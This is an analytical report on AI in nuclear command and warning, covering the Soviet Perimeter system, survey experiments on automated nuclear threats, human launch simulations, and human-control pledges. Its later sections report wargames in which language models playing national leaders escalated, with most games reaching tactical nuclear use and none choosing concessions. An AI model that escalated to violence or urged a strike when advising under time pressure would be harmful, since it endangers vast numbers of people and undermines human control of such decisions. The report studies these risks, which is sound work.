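Strategic Command is responsible for both nuclear operations and global strike, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, which contains his 2025 written answers from before he took over the command. The headquarters could therefore use any AI it acquires for nuclear planning, conventional planning or both.

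In 2026 Correll said he wanted AI to help spot patterns that leaders may have missed and to flag signs of change long before a human analyst could, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He also wants to combine data from space sensors with intelligence. He thinks the United States is "not where we need to be yet", partly because individual agencies and commands keep their data to themselves. The analyst's note about Minab was an example of this problem.

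Correll says AI will help people make key decisions but will not replace them. This does not answer the warning in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive, even if they make every decision themselves. The article calls for a thorough examination of the risks of using AI in conventional systems, sensors and intelligence as well as in nuclear command.

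In an August 2026 speech, Correll warned that opponents could use AI to speed up their targeting, which would shorten decision times and increase the risk of escalation, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. Russian or Chinese officers could say the same about American AI. Correll wants it to flag early signs of change, which would help a president rule out a false alarm but would also help one destroy missiles before launch. An opponent could not easily tell which of these the Americans were preparing for.

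## Perimeter: a retaliation system meant for wartime

In the late 1970s Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they had time to order retaliation. The United States was preparing to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the Kremlin thought they might reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. In 1980 President Carter signed a secret directive that made the Soviet leadership a target. The journalist David Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that American officials leaked that part so that Moscow would hear of it.

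Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, is a Soviet system that lets the crew of a bunker order a nuclear attack after the people who would normally order it are dead. American presidents had prepared for the same possibility by giving some generals and admirals advance authority to launch under certain conditions, known as pre-delegation. According to Blair (2014), the Soviet Union's centralized political culture ruled this out, so the Soviet leadership built deep command bunkers and automated part of the retaliation.

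Much of what outsiders know comes from Colonel Valery Yarynich, a Soviet communications specialist who worked on Perimeter in 1984, the year before it went on duty. He shared details with Blair in the early 1990s and later talked to Hoffman, whose obituary of him appeared in West Hawaii Today (2012). Blair's and Hoffman's accounts are therefore not independent, although Blair also interviewed other Russians who had designed or operated the system and checked key details with American officials.

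### From the switch to the launch order

In peacetime, Soviet missiles were physically unable to carry out a launch order. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), leaders first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a later order. The same command authorised a reserve command post to order a launch on its own if certain conditions were met. Because the preliminary command did not fire anything, leaders could send it in response to a warning they were still unsure about.

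Accounts differ on who switches the system on. Hoffman says the Soviet leader switched it on. According to Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), the General Staff does so by sending part of the missiles' unlock codes to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. These may be two steps of one procedure, in which the leaders approve the command and the General Staff transmits it. Podvig is firm that the preliminary command needs the leaders' approval.

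Hoffman describes three or four duty officers in a concrete sphere deep underground, with a checklist of three conditions. The system must be switched on, the officers must have lost all contact with the Kremlin and the military command, and there must be seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. Barrett writes in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that the system's sensors also measure light, radioactivity and air pressure.

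If the crew goes ahead, a buried antenna sends the order to command rockets up to 600 miles away. These fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, carrying radio transmitters that signal the nuclear missiles to launch without any action by their own crews. The Soviet Union tested the whole sequence on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow triggered a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, which relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan. That missile then flew to Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, but thought they were a routine test.

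### Who makes the decision

Blair, Hoffman and Podvig agree that the missiles can launch without their local crews, but disagree about whether a person still decides to fire them. In Blair's 1993 account, a small team only carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and the equipment forms the launch order itself. Hoffman says Soviet planners drew up a fully computerised version but found it too risky, so they kept officers in the bunker as a "human firewall". Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) describes Perimeter as just a communication system with no automatic response. Podvig thinks Blair mistook the ability to launch without local crews for the ability to launch without a human decision.

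The best evidence that Perimeter was not fully automatic is an internal Communist Party document from 1985 by Oleg Belyakov, who oversaw the arms industry for the party's Central Committee. He complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliation system, which leaders would switch on in a crisis after notifying the adversary. He is unlikely to have written this if Perimeter, which went on duty that year, already worked that way. Podvig concludes that the Soviet system never operated in a fully automatic mode.

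The document doesn't make clear how much freedom the officers have to decide whether to launch. Hoffman says the three conditions "empowered" them to launch, which suggests a choice, but an officer with written orders may feel he has none. Petrov could at least phone his superiors, and they reprimanded him for departing from procedure. Podvig now writes that no outsider knows how much autonomy the crew would have.

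Even less is known about Perimeter today. Hoffman, in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, writes that it still exists. Blair reported in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily to modernize it, but according to Barrett, Blair judged in a later book that the procedures had been only partly deployed. Podvig thinks Russian command procedures probably still follow the Soviet pattern, because the reasons behind them haven't changed.

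### How a conventional war could meet the conditions

Perimeter is normally switched off when tension is low, so it cannot order a launch by mistake then. In a war, leaders have a reason to switch it on. The enemy also has a reason to strike headquarters and communication centres, because they direct conventional forces, and those strikes could cut the crew's links. Barrett notes that American air doctrine would call for strikes on Russian command posts in a war near Russia's borders, and Ukraine has been hitting Russian military communication centres since June 2026. Two of the three conditions, that the system is on and that the crew's links are cut, could therefore be met even though nobody has used a nuclear weapon.

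An invented example shows how much protection this removes. Suppose the sensors falsely report a nuclear explosion in one hour out of a million, and in peacetime all the bunker's links fail in one hour out of 10,000. If the system were on and the failures were independent, both would happen in the same hour about once in 1.1 million years. If a war kept the links down half the time, a false report would coincide with a loss of links about once in 230 years, or 5,000 times as often. The sensors would be as reliable as before, but they and the crew would be almost the only safeguards left.

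The table follows a hypothetical war between Russia and NATO through to a mistaken launch.

| Step | What could stop the sequence there |
|---|---|
| Russian leaders expect a strike on Moscow and send the preliminary command | They decide to wait |
| Conventional strikes and cyberattacks cut the bunker's links to the leaders and the General Staff | One link survives |
| The sensors report a nuclear explosion | There has been no explosion and the sensors work correctly |
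| The crew considers whether to launch | The officers doubt the report or wait for more explosions |
| The command rockets take off | Nothing: Hoffman's book, quoted in The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, says there is no recalling them |

As long as the war stays conventional, the sequence should end at the third step. An exploding ammunition depot shakes the ground and gives off a flash, but it doesn't produce the radioactivity of a nuclear explosion.

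Meteors are a more unusual source of error. Barrett cites an estimate that about eight a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least one kiloton of TNT, comparable to a very small nuclear weapon. In October 1990 American satellites registered one over the Pacific as a possible nuclear event, and the Pentagon took months to establish what it was. But a meteor would have to explode near the sensors to trigger them. Assuming they respond to any such explosion within 100 kilometres, or about one part in 16,000 of the Earth's surface, the chance of one during a 30-day war would be about 1 in 25,000. This is probably an overestimate, because most meteors explode at great altitude.

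A real nuclear explosion set off by somebody else would be more dangerous. In a scenario Barrett invented, Russia has switched Perimeter on during a crisis with NATO. Terrorists then explode a nuclear weapon near Washington and, two minutes later, another near Moscow. The Moscow blast triggers the sensors and cuts the bunker's links at the same moment. The official inside feels the shock and sees that every condition is met, but doesn't know about the Washington explosion. He has an hour in which he can launch, far longer than an American president would have, but he can't consult anyone.

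The sensors in this scenario work correctly, but they can detect only an explosion, not who caused it, just as a warning satellite can detect a missile but not its warhead. An attack by a third country could be even more misleading, because it would probably combine explosions with attacks on communications.

The crew might hesitate over a single explosion, as Petrov did over five missiles. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for one detonation, assuming it was an accident. But Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve more missiles would be less convincing here. Blair describes declassified American studies which found that a small number of Soviet weapons could wipe out the American leadership and its means of sending launch orders. A Russian officer might assume that a few weapons could do the same to Moscow.

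Barrett suggested that the United States consider not developing more electromagnetic-pulse weapons that seem aimed at Russian command links. Just knowing that such weapons or cyberweapons exist could lead the crew to interpret a broken link as the start of a nuclear attack.

### A reason to wait

The main argument for Perimeter is that it could make a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who expects to die within ten minutes and lose his chance to retaliate has a strong reason to launch on warning. If he trusts Perimeter, he can switch it on and wait. The crew can retaliate for him if the warning was real, and has no grounds to fire if it was false, because no warheads will have exploded.

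This would have worked for all four of the false alarms between 1979 and 1995, since no explosion followed any of them. In the invented war described earlier, a leader who fired half the time on alarms he half believed had a 1 in 140 chance of a mistaken launch over 30 days. If he always waited, that risk would be replaced by the chance of a false explosion report while the links are down. With the figures used above, that chance is about 1 in 2,800, not counting the possibility that the crew would doubt the report. The exact ratio means little because all the figures are invented, but waiting has the advantage that an explosion is harder to mistake than a distant launch.

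Waiting is acceptable only if enough weapons survive. One Soviet document that Podvig cites assumed that about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The designers also required an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but that standard does not cover an authorised crew that draws the wrong conclusion.

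Podvig and Blair disagree about whether Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their territory before retaliating. Podvig writes that they normally would have, and that Soviet planners rejected launch on warning partly because their radars detected missiles too late. Blair writes that Moscow followed the United States in adopting launch on warning. Podvig's account is more detailed and draws partly on Yarynich's book and an interview about the history of the Soviet forces, so it is probably more accurate about normal Soviet procedure. It is less clear what Russia would do now. Its 2020 doctrine allows nuclear use if there is reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched at Russia, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep an attacker guessing, but a government that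 can either launch on warning or wait may not choose to wait.

Perimeter had this benefit even though it was secret. Barrett suggests that its most important audience was the Soviet generals, who would accept waiting only if they were sure of retaliation. But secrecy made the system useless for deterring the United States. Yarynich called the secrecy "utter stupidity", according to Hoffman. It also created a danger in wartime, because an enemy that did not know about Perimeter could bomb a communication centre without realizing that this met one of the conditions for a nuclear launch.

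Another objection is that the decision passes from the leaders to what Hoffman's book calls "relatively junior duty officers", who would know less than almost anyone else in the chain of command. They would have better evidence that a nuclear weapon had exploded than a president acting on a launch warning would, but worse evidence about who was responsible and whether the war could still be stopped.

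### Automated threats

Perimeter was built to retaliate. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) warns that a state could instead use automation to attack a neighbour and frighten off anyone who might help. A threat to start a nuclear war over a conventional conflict is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation. A computer does not factor in that retaliation unless somebody programs it to. Like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window, a leader who handed the decision to a computer could make the threat more believable by giving up the ability to back down.

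*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes in full the three survey experiments that tested the idea. Participants in Britain read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Vladimir Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

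Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and said whether Britain should join such an attack. Members of the public each read one version, while the members of Parliament read both, in random order, because there were so few of them.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
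| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
| Did it make people less willing to defy the threat? | Yes: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | No significant difference | Yes, support for defying it was about nine points lower |
| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

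Participants in the first experiment were told explicitly that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The second experiment left this out, which made the two versions more alike and may explain its weaker result.

In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz summarize their findings as showing that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Only the first experiment clearly found both effects. The politicians were more willing to back down even though they did not think nuclear use was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters. Reading both versions could also have drawn attention to the difference between them, though the researchers cite work that supports this kind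 of design.

In the first experiment, between 42% and 47% of participants still supported defying the automated threat. Participants were told that Russia had handed the decision to a machine, but a real government would have to work out whether Russia was bluffing. The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that automation could make a nuclear threat somewhat more effective, but weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a real crisis.

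The imagined system is also far more dangerous than Perimeter. It would fire on a warning of conventional missiles or aircraft, without requiring a nuclear explosion, a loss of contact or a crew's consent. A false alarm like those from the Patriot radars in 1991 could start a nuclear war.

### Does the United States need one?

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that the United States needs an automated nuclear response system because new Russian and Chinese weapons leave its leaders less and less time to react. Supporters of automation worry that weapons such as hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater drones might destroy the command system before a president could respond.

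Shrinking warning time could justify two very different machines. One would launch missiles on warning, faster than a human could, and would turn any convincing false alarm into a war. The other would wait for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter does, so it would not need to be fast. The second is much easier to defend, but Blair objected even to the human version of it in the United States. From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders could order retaliation if they had lost contact with the national leadership and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. In 1993 Blair presumed that these arrangements were still in force and wanted the president to revoke them, because he opposed any nuclear launch without the explicit permission of civilian leaders.

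Pre-delegating launch authority creates a risk that an officer will misuse it. Software would remove that risk, but it could contain a hidden fault or be hacked. A fully automatic American system would also break the country's pledge to keep a human in control of nuclear decisions.

On ChinaTalk's podcast episode *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, the senior White House official for arms control under President Biden, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear policy, discussed, among other topics, why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not, according to the episode's introduction. The history of the two systems offers some support for that view. Russia inherited a command system built on the refusal to delegate launch authority in advance, and by Postol's estimate its leaders would have far less warning of submarine-launched missiles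 than American leaders. But this explains only why Russia might want retaliation to be certain. Perimeter, as Hoffman and Podvig describe it, was designed to ensure retaliation while leaving the final decision to a person.

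## Experiments on people and language models under a nuclear warning

Very few people have ever had to consider a nuclear launch with enemy missiles apparently in the air. Barrett and colleagues had so little evidence about how leaders act in such a crisis that they let the chance of a launch in their fault tree range from zero to one. Researchers have tried to learn more by putting volunteers in the president's place, testing how far people trust advice from AI, and having language models play the leaders of nuclear powers.

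### Fifteen minutes as president

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, built a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit. "Biscuit" is the nickname of the card that carries the president's launch codes.

In one simulation, a participant wearing a headset plays the president while warning systems report nuclear missiles heading for the United States. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the participant has 15 minutes to choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people. A Guardian reporter who tried it was also advised to let the vice president order a launch if the president died first. The simulation ends when a military aide displays the codes needed for the order, and it deliberately leaves unclear what happens next.

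From September to December 2021, Weiner and Kütt ran the simulation with Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. They carried out one experiment and two controlled observations, then interviewed the participants. They deposited transcripts of the interviews and of the participants' actions in the simulation in a public archive (Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*).

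Most of the early participants chose one of the three strikes on offer, and "only very few decided not to respond," Kütt told the Guardian, whose report appears in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*. Weiner said people felt they were deciding under uncertainty. In a later summary, also published by the Program on Science and Global Security, the two researchers say their results cast doubt on whether any president would be likely to decide rationally facing an incoming strike.

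The count of choices alone cannot support that conclusion, because a president who was sure the attack was real might have reasons to retaliate, and another might decline out of panic. The interviews are better evidence because they can show whether people weighed the consequences or picked an option because time was running out.

The participants' choices are relevant to false alarms because anyone who orders a launch in those 15 minutes is launching on warning. If presidents behaved like most of these participants, the chance of a launch after a serious alarm would be in the upper half of the range that Barrett and colleagues allowed.

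There are reasons to expect a lower figure in reality. Nobody dies in a simulation, and people who volunteer for one may feel they are supposed to act. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point out that wargames in general give players a strong bias towards action that real life does not. Petrov, who knew his system from a whole career, did not believe the warning on his screen. On the other hand, 15 minutes is much longer than the seven or so in Blair's timeline.

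To find out how a conventional war would affect the decision to fire, researchers would have to tell some participants that one was under way and others that it was not, then compare how many in each group fired.

### How the list of options changes the choice

Weiner suspected that some people fire because nobody reminds them that they don't have to. She tested this in a survey experiment, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Some respondents could choose only between nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others could also choose not to launch. More people declined to launch when that option was listed, and those who switched would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concluded that they had wanted to hold fire but didn't think to ask for an option that wasn't on the list. Arithmetic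 of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* describes the same pattern, in which most people who aren't given a "no launch" option choose some form of retaliation, even if they are deeply uneasy about it.

A longer list of options can also make nuclear use more likely. In the survey that Slovic and Lin described, listing a larger strike made a smaller one look more acceptable. Psychologists call this the decoy effect. Cinemas use it when they price a medium popcorn just below a large one, so that the large looks like a bargain. Daniel Post, who worked on the survey research and once advised Strategic Command on nuclear strikes, told Scientific American that listing different options is enough to raise the chance of nuclear use.

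That line of research began with a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, which also used a hypothetical conventional war with Iran. About 56% of respondents approved of a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 Iranians to save 20,000 American troops, and about 48% approved if it killed 2 million. No missiles were heading for the United States in these scenarios, so the surveys are evidence about deliberate escalation in a conventional war with heavy casualties, whereas The Nuclear Biscuit is about responding to a warning.

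Weiner wants advisers to present the option not to launch as prominently as the others. This would cost almost nothing and need no new sensors or software. If it dissuaded one in four of the leaders who would otherwise have fired on a false alarm, it would cut the risk of a mistaken launch by a quarter. It would also make some leaders hold fire during a real attack, but they could still retaliate with whatever weapons survived. The size of the effect on a president is unknown, since a president has had briefings and drills that survey respondents have not.

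### Who trusts a machine's advice

Some earlier studies of trust in machines find automation bias, while others find that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tried to work out which people show which tendency. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* examined how people respond to their own machine, whereas the British surveys about automated nuclear threats, which Horowitz also worked on, tested how they respond to an opponent's.

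The experiment gave an identification task to a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants could get help from a decision aid, which the researchers described as either human or AI, and as either highly competent or less so.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate how good they are. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how the aid's competence was described.

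A warning crew that works with the same software every night, and has seen it fail, is probably at the more knowledgeable end of the scale. A president or minister who has used a chatbot but never seen the warning software make a mistake could be in the range where automation bias appears. A contractor or general who calls the system highly reliable may also change how much leaders trust it before it has produced any results.

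These inferences rest on members of the public doing a task in which nobody's life was at stake. If aversion to software grows with the stakes, leaders facing nuclear war might trust it less than the participants did. That would not always be safer, because a leader who refuses to believe software when it correctly identifies a false alarm loses a good reason to wait.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* also found certainty more dangerous than doubt, in a wargame about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems with 580 human players. Fear that their own systems were vulnerable gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, but overconfidence in their ability to hack the other side encouraged more aggressive counterforce campaigns. Players who knew their own systems were vulnerable were, however, drawn to automation or to delegating launch authority in advance, much as Soviet leaders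 were when they built Perimeter.

No public experiment appears to have given people a warning of nuclear attack and advice from an AI system at the same time. The experiments on people cover only one of the two, and the experiments on language models mostly have no human participants.

### Language models in charge of fictional states

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) put five language models in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from a list of actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent.

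A single model controlled all eight countries in each run, so the study could not show how a cautious model would respond to an aggressive one. It also had no human players for comparison. The models it tested are now several generations old, and the study matters mainly because it started this line of research.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London set newer models against each other in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

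On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a score, but the models saw only descriptions of the options.

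He also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident was told it was one.

### What happened in 95% of the games

Press reports disagree about Payne's main result. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes it as nuclear threats, while Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* describes it as nuclear strikes in 20 of the 21 games.

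In Payne's paper, at least one side used nuclear signalling in every game, and both sides did in 95% of them. Signalling includes announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, moving them forward or exploding one as a demonstration. Payne separately reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. There was none in at least one game, in which GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance and neither side went beyond the mildest nuclear signal in 40 turns.

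The press reports of nuclear strikes are therefore closer to what was new in the study, but 95% may be slightly too high. Payne counts a game as tactical use if either side reached a score of 450 (a limited nuclear strike) or higher. Two of the higher options, at 850 and 950, are only threats against cities. He mentions three occasions when a side apparently made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these happened in three different games and no strike followed, there were strikes in 17 games, or 81%. The number of games with a strike is therefore from 17 to 20.

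Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer, and models reached it only three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and an accident escalated it to full-scale nuclear war.

In 86% of the games, Payne's program caused accidents by changing the models' actions at random. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, takes this to mean that the models went further than their own reasoning justified, but the figure does not measure how often a model makes mistakes.

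No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest move they made was to return their forces to where they had been before the crisis, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of all moves. Weiner's respondents, by contrast, fired less often when they had an explicit way to hold back.

The game's rules may explain part of this. A side gained territory by taking a more extreme action than its opponent, and enough territory won the game, so a model that made concessions would usually lose territory. In a real war, a nuclear strike could lead to the attacker's own destruction. The game wore down both sides' forces, but a side could still win with an attack that provoked terrible retaliation.

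### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, though half of them ended well before that because one side won outright. If neither side had won outright by the deadline, the side with more territory won. The table's win counts exclude games that a model played against itself. On Payne's scale, 80 means a full-scale conventional assault and 175 means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward.

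| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

Claude and Gemini were about equally aggressive with and without deadlines, but GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive with them. Without a deadline, it reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in one of six attempts, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. With a deadline, it did so in all eight. If the deadline had made no difference and the attempts were independent, a split this lopsided would have a probability of about 1 in 330.

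So the change was probably not due to chance, but the deadline may not have been the only cause. The games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, the models read that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation. In another, defeat meant the destruction of their political system, and they read that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios.

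The game's deadlines also differ from the one a president faces during an alarm. A player who was behind on the last turn was certain to lose by doing nothing, whereas a president loses nothing by not responding to a false alarm. The game is closer to the end of a damage-limitation window, when a country is about to lose its chance to destroy enemy missiles. A model that seemed cautious in tests without time limits might recommend a strike in that situation. Payne concludes that testers should examine models under different kinds of time pressure, which also applies to models used for military advice.

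In one scenario, which comes fairly close to an attack warning, both sides received intelligence that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear first strike and might launch within hours. In one game, Gemini chose full-scale nuclear war by the fourth turn. Its stated reason was that time for a pre-emptive attack was running out. In another, Claude's first move was to return its forces to their starting positions. Its stated reasons were that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on a mistake could cause the war it was trying to prevent. Two headquarters with the same intelligence could therefore get opposite advice if they used different models.

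In one game, GPT-5.2 carried out major conventional operations for five turns in a row. Claude called this pattern completely reliable and predicted another conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold. A warning crew in a long conventional war could make the same mistake if it expected the next missile to be conventional because the last several hundred were. Average accuracy can hide such failures. Claude made the best predictions overall, but it underestimated the opponent's action by 200 points or more in 6% of them, and GPT-5.2 did so in 11% of its own.

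OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since Payne's tournament. Safety training may have made them more restrained, but testing that would require a new set of games. The tournament's 21 games were also too few to establish any but the largest differences between the models.

### Is it the model or the game?

League and Dawson expected to see the same escalation when they ran their own wargame in 2026, but at first they did not see it. Their models played two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. The models set their own goals and described their moves freely, without a list of options. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. When League and Dawson finally told Red to resolve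 the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed.

League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives may cause escalation more than any disposition in the models. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had proposed instead that language models escalate because their training texts contain much more about coercion and deterrence theory than about how to calm a crisis. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they cannot tell which explanation is right. They also cannot tell whether their results differed from Payne's because of the missing objectives or the missing list of options.

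Both explanations could be partly true. GPT-5.2 and Claude behaved very differently in the same scenarios of Payne's tournament, and the rules alone cannot explain the difference. But if objectives matter as much as League and Dawson suspect, a conventional war is a bad setting for AI advice, because military staff at war have an explicit objective. They are more likely to ask their software how to stop an offensive or retake a province than whether the war is worth continuing.

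### If no state lets a model decide

The obvious criticism of these simulations is that no government plans to let a language model order a nuclear launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites American law and an agreement between the American and Chinese presidents, and argues that politicians will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It adds that no data exist that a machine could learn from to fight a nuclear war. Payne agrees that nobody proposes handing over the decision, and describes his scenarios as deliberately artificial.

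He replies that models can still influence the people who decide. He expects AI to be involved in choosing targets, assessing escalation and communicating in a crisis. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist at Princeton, told Jacobs that military planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when they have very little time. The Iran war supports part of this reply, since a language model suggested targets to American planners and a chatbot's mistake nearly led troops to board a Chinese ship. Neither case involved a nuclear warning, and there is no public evidence that a language model advises any leader on such warnings.

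Even occasional reliance on software could change the chance of a launch. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader deciding alone would fire on 10% of serious false alarms. Software recommends firing on half of them, and the leader follows its recommendation one time in five and otherwise decides alone. The chance of a launch is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%, or 18%, nearly double, even though a human makes every decision. Software that recommended firing on only 1% of false alarms would lower the chance to about 8%, but a rule that a human must decide would allow both systems.

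The critics have a stronger case about how the models were used. Payne told them to play two national leaders, one of whom had a reputation for bravado and a high tolerance for risk. A model asked to advise a cautious president might write something quite different. Payne answers that each model kept its own style whichever leader it played, but this does not show how it would behave as an adviser. An experiment could test that directly by giving officers the same ambiguous warning, with a model's advice in some cases and without it in others, and counting how many recommended a launch.

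## Human-control pledges and measures to protect warning systems

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly backed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Their statements mostly concern the decision to fire, but AI is more likely to be used earlier, when crews assess a warning and staff prepare the options. Other measures, some decades old, are meant to keep warning systems working and to stop leaders from misreading them.

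### What governments have promised

In 2021 an American advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, recommended that nuclear powers declare that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested a similar statement that year. He recalled on ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the idea odd because they could not imagine why anyone would let AI decide.

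By 2022, human control over the use of nuclear weapons was official policy in France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The three countries included it in a joint paper for that year's conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and the Biden administration repeated it in its Nuclear Posture Review. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the texts. The last column of the table is an interpretation.

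| Text | What it requires | Does it cover the warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper of the three powers, 2022 | "Human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Arguably, through "informing" |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US defence law for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | No |
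| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions | Arguably, through "informing" |

The joint paper requires human involvement in actions critical to informing a nuclear decision, which clearly include assessing a missile warning. But an officer who approves a computer's assessment without seeing the sensor data is also involved, and the paper doesn't specify how much the officer must be able to check. The American law applies later, when crews carry out an order, so software that wrongly reported an attack would not violate it.

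Pranay Vaddi, formerly President Biden's senior arms control official, would not call the Biden-Xi statement an agreement. Each government put the same sentence in its own account of the meeting. Vaddi still counts that as a success because China rarely commits itself on nuclear policy.

The Trump administration has kept the American policy. A senior defence official told the Washington Post this in February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*, and the May report to the NPT conference confirmed it. The wording changed slightly. The 2022 posture review required a human for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the decision, but the May report omits those words. On a strict reading, one person somewhere in the warning process might now be enough. There is no sign that the administration intended this, and the Arms Control Association treats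 the report as a reaffirmation of the policy.

Russia told the same conference that human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by its top leaders. It has resisted more precise language, and in December 2024 it opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. Perimeter could fit the Russian wording if the bunker crew has a real choice about whether to launch, although the leaders who are supposed to oversee the system might be dead by then.

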